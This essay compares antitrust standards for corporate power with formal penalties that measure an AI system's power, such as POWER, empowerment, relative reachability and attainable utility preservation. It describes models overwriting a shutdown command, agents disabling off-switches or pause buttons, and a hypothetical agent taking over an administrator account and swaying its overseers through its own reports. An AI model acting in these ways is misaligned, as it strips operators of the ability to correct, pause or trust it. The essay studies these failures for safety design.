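Hovenkamp makes a similar complaint about barring platforms from competing with the businesses that rely on them. Under a complete ban, Microsoft could not sell its Office programs and Nintendo could not make Mario games. He also rejects a narrower rule that would stop platforms from using sales data to decide which products to copy. He argues that a copy of a product not protected by patent or copyright is simply new competition. The Nintendo example is a strong argument against a broad ban, but his objection to the narrower rule is less convincing, because a seller that expects the platform to copy every success has less reason to develop anything new.

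He also warns that punishing bigness would discourage investment, since firms pay for research in the hope of growing. A limit on acquisitions would discourage investment less than a policy of breaking up every firm above a certain size, because it leaves firms free to grow by inventing things.

### Who pays the higher price

Hovenkamp expects the poorest people to suffer most if a power-based rule raises prices. If a limit on the size of grocery chains made food 4% more expensive, a household that earns $2,000 a month and spends $500 of it on food would pay $20 more, or 1% of its income. A household that earns $10,000 and spends $1,000 on food would pay $40 more, or 0.4%.

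A measure of the chains' power would leave out both losses. Consumer surplus would include them, but it would count the richer household's loss as twice as large. Hovenkamp's concern for the poor is therefore a good reason to look at prices, but the consumer welfare standard does not capture that concern very well either.

Poorer people may also be the workers or small suppliers who lose when a buyer becomes powerful. Whether they gain overall from a limit on firm size depends on the industry, and on whether large firms there have lower costs and pass the savings on.

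### Small firms that collude

Fifty plumbers with equal shares of a city's trade have a concentration index of 200, which is very low. If they secretly agree to charge 30% more, the index stays at 200 because they remain separate businesses. No cap on size or market share would apply to any of them.

Neo-Brandeisians do not propose to legalize price-fixing, so this gap would matter only if a measure of size or concentration replaced the existing rules. But it shows that power can come from coordination. When fifty plumbers compete for work, a customer depends very little on any one of them, but if they act together, the customer depends heavily on the group. An enforcer could detect the cartel's power by measuring customers' dependence on the whole group, but would first have to discover that the plumbers were acting together.

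The example also complicates Khan's proposal to let small businesses coordinate when bargaining with stronger parties. The law may need to protect sellers who jointly demand a lower fee from a dominant platform, but not plumbers who jointly overcharge households. Comparing how much each side depends on the other helps separate these cases. But the sellers could use the same organization to raise prices for shoppers, so a court would still have to watch what shoppers pay.

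Herbert Hovenkamp, in *Antitrust Policy After Trump* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026), blames such confusions on the word "competition". Some people think a market with fifty small sellers is more competitive than one with ten larger firms, even if the ten have lower costs and charge less. He thinks *Brown Shoe* made this mistake.

### When the measures disagree

A hypothetical merger between two food wholesalers saves shoppers 6 million a year. Farmers who supply the wholesalers lose their best alternative buyer, so switching buyers would cost them 9 million a year more than before. The merged firm also spends 300,000 more on lobbying.

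These figures cannot simply be added up. The shoppers' 6 million is a gain they receive, while the farmers' 9 million is only what the firm could now threaten to take from them. The lobbying figure is a cost to the firm and a poor measure of the harm to anyone else. If a court left lobbying aside and gave each unit of dependence half the weight of a unit of savings, the merger would come out 1.5 million ahead. At a weight of 0.8, it would come out 1.2 million behind. The decision depends on whether the weight is above or below two thirds, and the correct weight can't be found in the antitrust statutes or in political theory.

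Erik Hovenkamp calls this problem a "blank check". He assumes that neo-Brandeisians would use democracy as a background reason for stricter rules and would not want judges to measure the harm to it in each case, which would be hopeless. He asks how many break-ups would then be enough to protect democracy, and which contracts a court must forbid. If the answer can be whatever an official wants, the goal gives no guidance and becomes "a license to take any actions one likes".

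The objection is strong against a judge who decides cases by appealing to democracy, but weaker against a legislature. Lawmakers set voting ages and speed limits without a formula, and voters can replace them if they choose badly. Consumer welfare cases can also require weighing one group's losses against another's gains with no agreed way to do it, as when a merger costs authors money and saves readers money. The problem is less severe under that standard, though, because most cases involve a single group and a loss that can at least be expressed in money.

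### The cost of mistakes

Judge Frank Easterbrook's error-cost argument for leniency depends on how long a court's mistakes last. He expected markets to undo the harm from a mistaken acquittal sooner than courts would reverse a mistaken ban.

The argument becomes clearer with numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a practice is harmful. It costs buyers *H* a year if it is harmful and benefits them by *B* a year if it is not. The harm from wrongly allowing it lasts *t* years, and the loss from wrongly forbidding it lasts *T* years. A court that wants to minimize the expected cost of its mistakes should forbid the practice if

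*p* × *H* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *B* × *T*.

When the yearly harm and benefit are equal, the result depends on how long each mistake lasts.

| Harm lasts if the court wrongly allows the practice | Loss lasts if the court wrongly forbids it | Probability of harm needed to forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20 years | Over 80% |
| 20 years | 20 years | Over 50% |
| 40 years | 20 years | Over 33% |

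Easterbrook's conclusion follows only if markets correct themselves much faster than courts do. But a mistaken acquittal also sets a precedent, which other firms can rely on for years. And if companies use their profits to lobby for laws that keep rivals out, as Zingales fears, their power may last far longer than five years.

Under a power-based standard, judges would have to weigh influence against price with no agreed scale, so they would probably make more mistakes, both prohibiting harmless conduct and allowing harmful conduct. Long-lasting power is a reason to accept more mistaken prohibitions, but it does not help judges identify which firms have such power.

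### Fixed rules and contested models

Fixed rules are one way to avoid the weighing. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and leading neo-Brandeisian, wants "administrable, publicly legible rules, with less discretion for judges". Lawmakers would weigh influence, dependence and price once, when they wrote the rule. A court would then only need to determine which side of the line a firm was on.

Defenders of this approach also point out that consumer welfare cases depend on expert predictions that are themselves open to dispute. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks is a good example. The two companies, which sold wireless networks to large organizations, were the second and third largest suppliers in the United States, behind Cisco. The Justice Department sued to stop the $14 billion deal in January 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order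 Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) compares the evidence from the two sides' experts:

| | Government's expert | Hewlett Packard's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Merged firm's market share | 26.7% | 27.1% |
| Increase in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 343 | 331 |
| Index after the merger | 3,874 | 3,364 |

The experts nearly agreed on the merged firm's market share, but the parties disagreed about the merger's effects. Hewlett Packard said the merger would create a stronger challenger to Cisco. Carl Shapiro, an economist working for a group of states that opposed the deal, warned that the merged firm and Cisco would compete less vigorously for each other's customers. A fixed limit of 25% would have blocked the merger, and a limit of 30% would have allowed it. A judge applying either limit would not have had to decide which prediction was right.

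However, American law already has two thresholds for presuming that a merger is harmful, and they give different results. The merger guidelines that the FTC and Justice Department issued in 2023 presume harm when a merger raises the index by more than 100 points to above 1,800. This deal easily exceeded both figures. But the merged firm's market share fell short of the 30% that triggered the Supreme Court's presumption in *Philadelphia National Bank*, and Judge Casey Pitts treated this as a reason to think the government might lose at trial.

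Congress could resolve that conflict by choosing one line, but it could not so easily end disputes about which products belong in a market. Meta's market share was 30% if the market included YouTube and 54% if it did not, so a 40% limit would have left the judge with the same dispute. Fixed rules avoid predictions about prices, but courts applying rules based on market share must still decide which products compete.

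### What officials did with the law

Standards also differ in how much freedom they give officials. American enforcement since 2021 offers some evidence about this, because the government's aims changed greatly while the courts kept applying much the same law.

Herbert Hovenkamp complains that enforcers under President Biden too often challenged large, innovative firms to protect smaller and less innovative ones, but he considers their approach more principled than what followed. The Trump administration did, however, keep Biden's 2023 merger guidelines in February 2025, and Judge Pitts still called them the current guidelines in August 2026.

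The guidelines did not determine the outcome of the Hewlett Packard case. The company hired three people with connections to the administration to lobby for the deal. It also offered an "Invest in America" plan, promising to spend more than $70 billion in the United States over five years. Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, objected strongly to including such a plan in a merger settlement. Her deputy Roger Alford testified that Slater said the lobbyist Mike Davis had threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve the deal.

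Slater's staff wanted the companies to sell Juniper's wireless business. Hewlett Packard refused and appealed to more senior officials at the Justice Department, arguing among other things that the merger would help national security. Less than two weeks before the scheduled trial, those officials agreed to much easier terms. The company had to sell a product line with about 0.1% of the market and license some of Juniper's software to another firm. The department fired Alford and another of Slater's deputies, William Rinner, for what it called insubordination.

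Slater left in February 2026. Judge Pitts writes that she resigned, while *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Trump Antitrust* (2026), by the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly campaign group, says she was fired. Herbert Hovenkamp, who disagrees with that group about most of antitrust law, also believes the administration forced her out for doing her job.

The Justice Department disputes this account. In MLex's *'Politically motivated charade' on HPE-Juniper should end now, US DOJ official says* (2026), a senior Antitrust Division official says no customer objected to the settlement during the public comment period and accuses thirteen Democratic state attorneys general of seeking partisan advantage.

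### A judge with a broader test

The Hewlett Packard settlement also shows how a court may apply a test broader than consumer welfare. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, a judge must decide whether a government antitrust settlement is "in the public interest", considering its effect on competition and on the public generally. Congress passed the law after a scandal in which the conglomerate ITT allegedly offered to help pay for the 1972 Republican convention in return for a lenient settlement, so political influence was one of the problems the law's sponsors had in mind.

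Judge Pitts found that the companies had failed to disclose some of their contacts with officials, and that the government had failed to disclose some of the remedies it had considered. But he ruled that he could not reject a settlement solely because of the way officials had reached it. He looked mainly at competition. He wrote that there was "little doubt" the merger might reduce it, but if he refused the settlement, the government might lose at trial or drop its case. He approved the settlement because he considered weak conditions better than none.

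The Sling's *The Fatally Flawed HPE-Juniper Decision* compares this to approving a plea bargain after the defendant's family has slipped the prosecutor $100. It adds that almost any settlement looks good next to no settlement. This is a serious flaw in the judge's comparison, because the less willing officials are to fight a case, the weaker the terms that will pass. But Pitts could not block the merger himself in this proceeding, and rejecting the settlement might have let it go ahead with no conditions.

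Congress gave judges a broad test, partly in response to suspected corruption, but Judge Pitts still reduced it largely to effects on competition. Other judges might do the same with a law telling them to consider "corporate power", unless Congress specified what they should count.

### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

In March 2026, the Justice Department also settled its 2024 lawsuit against Live Nation, which promotes concerts, runs venues and owns Ticketmaster. The settlement, reached during the trial, let the company keep Ticketmaster. ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026) lists the main terms: a $280 million fund, a 15% limit on fees at Live Nation's amphitheatres, a four-year limit on exclusive deals with venues, and access for rival ticket sellers to Ticketmaster's system.

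A fee cap addresses price but not dependence. The rival company AEG argues that other ticket sellers would have to work through Ticketmaster's system, and that Ticketmaster could charge them for access and might obtain their commercial data, an arrangement AEG calls "court-sanctioned platform dependency". AEG estimates that Ticketmaster would still control about 6,500 of the 7,500 events held each year at major venues. Another competitor, SeatGeek, says that venues feared losing Live Nation's concerts if they changed ticket sellers. Both companies would gain from tougher terms, so their claims call for some caution.

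Many of the states refused to settle. Common Dreams' *'Decades in the Making'* (2026) reports that a jury ruled against Live Nation in April. The Justice Department still defends its deal, saying it will free artists and venues much faster than any remedy the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. Herbert Hovenkamp blames the weak terms on White House interference. Attorneys general from both parties have asked the judge for details of the negotiations (Law360, *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal*). In late November, the judge's review of the settlement and the states' attempt to break up the company were both still pending, according to Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026).

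### Do broad aims invite political use?

In March 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and Omeed Assefi, who took over the Antitrust Division after Slater left, said that merger reviews could consider national security and supply chains as well as prices. They saw no need to abandon traditional antitrust principles, as Fortes (2026) reports in *US antitrust need not sideline consumer welfare for industrial policy*.

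Three months later, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) gave the president more control over who applies these principles. Trump had fired two Democratic FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, who answers to the people. The Court overruled whatever remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected the commissioners. An FTC with broad aims would now pursue whichever of them the president preferred.

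These events support the fear that broad aims open antitrust enforcement to political use. Hewlett Packard's lobbyists could offer benefits for national security and domestic investment that had no connection with competition in wireless networks. The narrow standard gave Slater's staff a principled reason to refuse. Rinner said in a speech during the negotiations that the division would not seek relief "that cannot be justified in federal court". The investment plan did not appear in the final settlement, and Judge Pitts called it irrelevant. If the law had told officials to consider jobs and national resilience, the company could have presented the same plan as a legal argument.

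But those are not neo-Brandeisian aims, and a standard can be broader than consumer welfare without including everything a government might want. Someone who wanted to disperse corporate power would have opposed a merger that reduced the number of large suppliers from three to two, and Slater herself rejected the idea that creating a "national champion" would make the country safer.

The same events also support the opposite conclusion, that the consumer welfare standard did not protect against lobbying. In its complaint against Hewlett Packard, the government predicted higher prices and lower quality, just as the standard requires, and lobbying succeeded anyway. A standard determines what judges may condemn, but it cannot make officials bring a case or see it through. Hewlett Packard could therefore succeed by getting the government to stop, without persuading a judge that its merger was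 good for customers.

The consumer welfare standard protects companies from political attack much better than it protects the public from political favours. If a president wanted to break up a hostile newspaper group, the government would have to prove that the group had restrained competition and left readers, advertisers or other trading partners worse off. Under a test that counted political influence, the group's editorials could become evidence against it. That risk is the best reason to keep political influence out of the legal test, even for people who consider it a real harm.

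The protection is incomplete, however, because a company seeking merger approval may accept political conditions to avoid a long delay. The American Economic Liberties Project says that Ferguson imposed "illegal censorship requirements" on a merger between advertising agencies, seemingly as a favour to Elon Musk. If both sides agree to such terms, a court may never examine them closely.

State governments also use settlements to obtain things that a consumer welfare judgment would not normally provide. Twelve states sued in July 2026 to stop Paramount's $81 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which the Justice Department had cleared (Grantham-Philips, *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout*, 2026). They argued that the deal would reduce choice and raise prices. Paramount settled by promising to release at least 30 films a year in cinemas and to negotiate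 the two companies' cable channels separately for five years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. federal judge clears way for Paramount-Warner merger* (2026). It also promised to invest $1.5 billion in American film and television, support workers affected by the merger, and set up a board to monitor the editorial independence of CBS and CNN.

Some of these terms protect competition, but the news board is a response to political power. People who approve of it and object to Hewlett Packard's investment plan need a reason other than that the plan's aims go beyond competition. They could argue that the news board would restrain the merged company's power, while the investment plan was a payment for allowing a merger.

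Letting several independent enforcers sue may be a better safeguard than any choice of standard. The states took the Live Nation case to a verdict after the federal government had settled. Judge Pitts pointed out that they could also still bring their own case against Hewlett Packard. To win, they would have to show that the merger weakened competition with Cisco rather than strengthened it. Under a fixed 25% limit on market share, they would need to prove only the merged firm's share. State officials have political motives too, but those motives would matter less if a company could check in advance whether it was over the limit.

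## How formal penalties measure an AI system's power

A statute can refer to power and leave judges to decide what that means in each case. An AI system that chooses thousands of actions a day needs a measure it can calculate. An AI power penalty usually works by subtracting measured power from the reward the system tries to maximize:

score = task reward − weight × measured power.

The task reward is a number that reflects how well the system has done its job. The weight determines how much reward the system should give up to avoid one unit of power.

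In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use the same form to discourage side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. They prefer a penalty to a prohibition because some tasks require irreversible steps, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Under a penalty, the robot will still break the eggs if the reward is large enough.

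The main measures of an AI system's power are based on what the system could do, so they include power it never uses, as Pettit's account of domination does.

### Why a system might gather power without being told to

Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with most goals, so a system may seek them whatever its task. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this claim for simplified worlds in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states and earns a reward in each.

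Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is being shut down. If the designer assigns four different rewards to these states at random, shutdown has the highest reward only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the best plan is to avoid it. With a thousand other states, shutdown would be best about once in a thousand times. The theorems generalize this reasoning. If one action leads to a copy of all the options that another action offers, plus some others, most ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action.

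In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) drew a much stronger conclusion, predicting that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that the theorems support anything like this. He points out that something can be useful for an agent's goal without the agent pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems also mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which are far less drastic than disempowering humanity.

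His main objection is that the share of possible reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is weak evidence of which ones designers will choose. By analogy, someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Three of these four acts are terrible, but we can't infer from this what a decent person will do.

Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change. Suppose a designer adds "Dreamland" to the four-state world. Dreamland is a group of 96 connected states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. The best state is now in Dreamland 96% of the time. If the agent would go there, designers have an easy way to make it harmless. If it would treat all 96 states as much the same, the number of states doesn't matter, and the argument about shutdown no longer works either.

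This is a convincing objection to using the theorems as a forecast. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may be hard to find rewards without bad incentives. But the case for a penalty doesn't depend on forecasting catastrophe, because a system that maximizes task reward will take any extra access that makes the task even slightly easier, unless something outweighs the benefit.

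Experiments on real models usually test for power-seeking through proxies. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which models were told to shut down partway through a set of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. These models might have been seeking power, or just trying to finish the problems. A formal measure requires no guess about motives because it is based on what an action makes possible.

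### Counting goals, signals and states

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write as POWER, is

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average over goals *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Each goal *R* is a reward function, which gives every state a number. *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward under *R* that an agent could expect to collect from state *s* onwards. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't affect that reward, and the fraction at the front converts the total into roughly an average per step.

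If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With *n* such states, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), so each new option adds less than the last. Going from one option to two adds about 0.17, while going from ten to twenty adds only about 0.04.

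The result depends on which goals are included in the average. If the only goal were to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER. Gaining POWER can also be a detour, because the quickest route to some goals leads through states with few options.

Empowerment is an older measure that leaves goals out. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to future states, meaning the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action could carry about what happens next:

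empowerment = maximum over ways of choosing actions of *I*(action; future state),

where *I* is mutual information, measured in bits. If each action reliably produces a different state, empowerment is the logarithm to base 2 of the number of reachable states. An agent with 4 reachable states has 2 bits and an agent with 16 has 4 bits. If its buttons send it to one of 16 states at random, whichever one it presses, it has 0 bits, because its choice makes no difference.

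Researchers have considered penalizing an agent's empowerment directly, since an agent with more control can do more damage. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) object that the measure is too sensitive to how a designer encodes the actions. It also weights all distinguishable states equally. An agent that can set a lamp to 16 levels of brightness has twice as many bits of empowerment as one that can open or close each of two floodgates.

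Relative reachability measures how much an agent has closed off. Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's current state *s* with a baseline state *s′*, which is where things would otherwise have been:

relative reachability penalty = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

In this formula, *R*(*s*; *x*) stands for how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, its value is 1 if the agent can eventually get there and 0 otherwise. Suppose a small world has 20 states, all reachable from the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner makes 8 of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.4, while pushing it along a wall makes 2 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.1. An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

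Relative reachability penalizes an agent only for making states harder to reach. An agent that acquires the password to every computer in a building makes no state harder to reach, so its penalty is zero. The measure therefore protects against irreversible damage but is a poor way to penalize gaining power.

In a more recent proposal, *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) define an AI agent's power as the set of tools it can use in its current state. They limit this power by removing tools that they predict would lead to unsafe states, rather than by penalizing the agent, so the agent cannot use a removed tool however large the reward.

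All these measures depend on the designer's list of states, goals or tools, much as measured concentration depends on how a court defines the market. If the designer lists "send an email" as one goal but divides "move a file" into ten, the result will mostly measure the system's power over files.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its task. The designer supplies a set of these auxiliary goals. For each action, the agent estimates how much reward it could obtain on each goal after taking the action and after doing nothing. In the averaged form that Krakovna and colleagues use,

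AUP penalty = average over auxiliary goals *i* of |*V*ᵢ(after acting) − *V*ᵢ(after doing nothing)|.

Suppose an AI agent must fix a fault in a company's billing software. It can take over an administrator account, which makes the repair easier and earns a task reward of 10. Or it can use a minimal route with the permissions it already has, which takes longer and earns 9. The table shows how much reward the agent could obtain on four auxiliary goals.

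| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After the minimal route | After the administrator route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read staff email | 10 | 10.5 | 16 |
| Change other programs | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Run large calculations | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Finish a backup on time | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Average change, ignoring sign | – | 0.25 | 3 |

At a weight of 0.5, the minimal route scores 9 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 8.875 and the administrator route scores 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 8.5, so the agent takes the minimal route. At a weight of 0.3, the minimal route scores 8.925 and the administrator route scores 9.1, so the agent takes over the account. The two routes tie at a weight of about 0.364, where the penalty on the extra change of 2.75 equals the extra reward of 1.

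The original version in *Conservative Agency* divides the total change by the total reward attainable after doing nothing, which is 40 in this example. Doubling every number in the table therefore doesn't change the penalty.

AUP counts increases as well as decreases. If it counted only decreases, the administrator route would have a penalty of 0.25, from the delayed backup, and the minimal route 0.125. The agent would take over the account at any penalty weight below 8. Turner and colleagues chose to count increases because an agent that avoids shutdown by hiding from its operators can achieve more than one that they switch off, so a penalty on decreases alone would never discourage it from hiding.

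AUP penalizes any change in the agent's power, whether a gain or a loss. An action that left the agent 3 worse off on every auxiliary goal would incur the same penalty as the administrator route, although it reduces the agent's power. Designers who care only about gains would need to modify the penalty.

The first tests, in 2019, used tiny grid worlds and are now mainly of historical interest. Their most surprising result was that auxiliary goals chosen at random worked well, and in one test five were enough to prevent side effects. When the penalty weight was above 1 in the original formula, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the target ended the episode, which reduced the agent's prospects on every auxiliary goal to zero, and the penalty for this exceeded the reward for the task. Turner later extended the method to more complex worlds based on John Conway's Game of Life. But he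 wrote in his thesis that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

### The inaction baseline

A penalty on change needs a baseline. AUP compares acting with doing nothing, much as antitrust law compares a market with and without a merger.

Using the starting state of the world as the baseline would give an agent a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a customer at a conveyor-belt restaurant is about to eat a dish of sushi. Eating it is irreversible, so a robot that must keep the world as it was will take the dish off the belt.

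The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But if the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt, the rescue departs from the baseline, in which the vase breaks. The robot can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty, which researchers call offsetting.

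The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalized once for rescuing the vase, and breaking it afterwards would count as a new change. However, this baseline can miss effects that take time. Suppose operators will switch an agent off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now appears to make little difference. With the discount rate of 0.996 used in the 2019 tests, the measured penalty on a goal of staying on would be 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. The simplest version of AUP did disable its off-switch in this test. The remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction after each choice and compare the results.

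These baselines were designed to prevent side effects, and they work differently for power. In the billing example, the agent receives one penalty under the stepwise baseline for taking over the administrator account. Keeping the account then adds no penalty, because the agent would also keep it by doing nothing. Giving it back would again change what the agent can do by 3, so the agent would receive a second penalty. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent would receive a penalty for as long as it kept the account and could end the penalty by giving it up. Offsetting is a fault when it leads the agent to break a vase, but a designer would want it from an agent that has finished with its access.

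### Measuring the power people keep

A designer could instead measure what people can do and reward the system for protecting or increasing it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define one person's power as

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*,

where the sum covers all the goals *g* that the person might have, and *V*(*g*) is the probability that they would achieve *g* if they tried. The system doesn't need to know what the person actually wants. The exponent *ζ* is greater than 1, and usually 2, so that reliable options count for more than doubtful ones. Someone who can choose any of four goals and be sure of achieving it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt has only a 50% chance of success, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the person has 0 bits.

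Unlike empowerment, this measure accounts for human mistakes. A system that maximized empowerment would give people as many options as possible, while one that used this measure would stop adding options when people began to choose badly.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of axioms. It replaces the probability of achieving a goal with a discounted probability, so goals that take longer count for less. It then combines the power of different people as

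*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξW*),

where the sum covers everyone affected and *ξ* sets how strongly the formula protects those with least power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and *ξ* is 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so *P* is 0. If the system takes away one person's only choice, that person's term rises to 1, and *P* falls below 0 however much power the other person gains. Adding up consumer surplus would allow a large enough gain for one buyer to make up for any loss to another.

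The 2025 paper tested the idea in a small grid world where a person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door they could not open. The robot learned only to increase the person's power. It did not know which square the person wanted and received no reward for helping them reach it. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the measure can produce helpful behaviour without a stated task, but the test had only one person and one door, so it doesn't show how the measure would work among people with conflicting aims. The 2026 paper contains proofs but no new experiment.

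Heitzig and Potham expect some good side effects. The system would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, make commitments that people can plan around, and usually divide resources equally. They also expect some worrying ones:

- It might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can understand.
- It might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate.
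- It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help.
- It might even disable a pause button. In one calculation, its help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100, and it leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven.

The last two are serious faults in a safety measure, because operators most need an off-switch when a system's estimate of its own usefulness is wrong.

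The measure can also reward dependence. Suppose a person can achieve any of 8 goals alone (3 bits). With a system's help they can achieve 16 (4 bits), but they lose their old skills, so if the system stopped working they could achieve only 2 (1 bit). The measure would record a gain as long as the system predicted that it would keep helping. The garden tool seller was in a similar position after the platform cut its fee.

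Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it may break down or turn against people. With a simple average of the figures in this example, the help would then be worth having only if the chance of a breakdown were below one in three. Their full formula would be more cautious because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

### Setting the weight

In the billing example, a small change in the weight reversed the agent's choice, but AUP does not determine what the weight should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists this as one of three limitations of the original method. The other two are that AUP requires the agent to work out the best possible result on every auxiliary goal, and that it gives no guarantee about how often things will go wrong.

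Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which could be smaller AI models or simple safety checks. The penalty is the total amount by which these scores differ between a proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. After each action, the method adjusts the weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × (loss − target).

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, and the target is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate. Suppose the target is 5%, the step size is 0.1 and the weight in the billing example starts at 0.3. The agent takes over the administrator account. If this does harm, the weight rises by 0.095 to 0.395, and the agent takes the minimal route the next time it faces the same choice. Each harmless action then lowers the weight by 0.005. After seven harmless actions, the weight is 0.36 and the agent takes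 over an administrator account again. If taking over an account always does harm, the agent soon settles into doing it once in every twenty actions, which is the 5% target.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. The proof assumes that a high enough weight eventually prevents harm, so it fails if the cautious default is dangerous. In one test, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to misbehave on software repairs. In another, the method substantially reduced ethical violations in a set of games while the agent still earned reward. In both tests, the observed rates of harm were close to the targets.

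A guaranteed average is useful when each mistake is small, but it is much less reassuring for power, because a single successful seizure of control could prevent any later correction. Adjusting the penalty's weight also depends on detecting harm. If an agent takes over an administrator account and does nothing bad with it, the loss is 0 and the weight falls, making the next takeover more likely. The penalty on each action would then measure capacity, but its weight would depend on outcomes. Designers could avoid this by recording the takeover itself as a loss, whether or not harm followed.

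## Choosing what an AI power penalty should count

Antitrust lawyers disagree about whether to act against power before anyone has misused it, and designers of AI systems face the same question. The lawyers and economists discussed so far wrote mainly about companies, so applying their tests to an AI system's objective is an analogy, and it fails where AI systems differ from companies. In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, Crane (2024) links the two subjects directly by predicting that regulators will eventually have to control the objectives of AI systems because antitrust law will stop working.

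### A purchasing agent without complaints

A hypothetical company runs an AI agent that buys supplies for small firms such as cafés, garages and dental practices. It has 500 clients in its first year and 6,000 in its third, because it gets better prices than they could get themselves. No client has complained. A designer could judge the agent on five counts:

- Harm to users is any rise in what a client pays for the same supplies.
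- Resources and access are what the agent can spend or operate.
- Influence over overseers is how far the agent sways the people who decide what it may do. The company's staff rule on its requests for wider permissions, mostly by reading reports that the agent writes. For a random sample of requests, they get an independent report instead. The gap between the two approval rates is a rough measure of influence.
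- Users' dependence is what a client would lose by switching to its best alternative.
- Control over rules is how many others must follow terms that the agent sets.

| Count | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users (yearly cost of supplies per client) | $94,000 | $92,000 |
| Resources and access (spending the agent handles) | $47 million | $552 million |
| Influence over overseers (gap in approval rates) | 5 points | 26 points |
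| Users' dependence (per client) | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Control over rules (suppliers who must follow its terms) | 0 | 900 |

Before the agent arrived, each client paid $100,000 a year. In the first year, a client could still go back to buying for itself at that price. By the third year, the client no longer employs anyone who knows the suppliers, and buying for itself would cost $112,000.

A designer who counted only harm to users would conclude that the agent gets better every year. The other four counts all rise. The agent harms its suppliers, whom this designer doesn't count, by making them wait 60 days for payment. The delay costs each supplier $5,000 a year, or $4.5 million in total. They accept it because losing the agent's orders would cost each of them $40,000. The trading-partner version of the consumer welfare standard can count such losses, and an AI penalty could too.

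### Measures for each count

Some measures from antitrust and AI research come close to these counts, though few fit exactly.

| Count | Closest measure for companies | Closest measure for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | Consumer surplus | Overman and Bayati's rate of harm |
| Resources and access | Firm size | POWER, empowerment, AUP, or a list of tools |
| Influence over overseers | Lobbying spending | Empowerment, limited to overseers' decisions |
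| Users' dependence | Emerson's dependence | Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power |
| Control over rules | The Digital Markets Act's thresholds | AUP, with suitable auxiliary goals |

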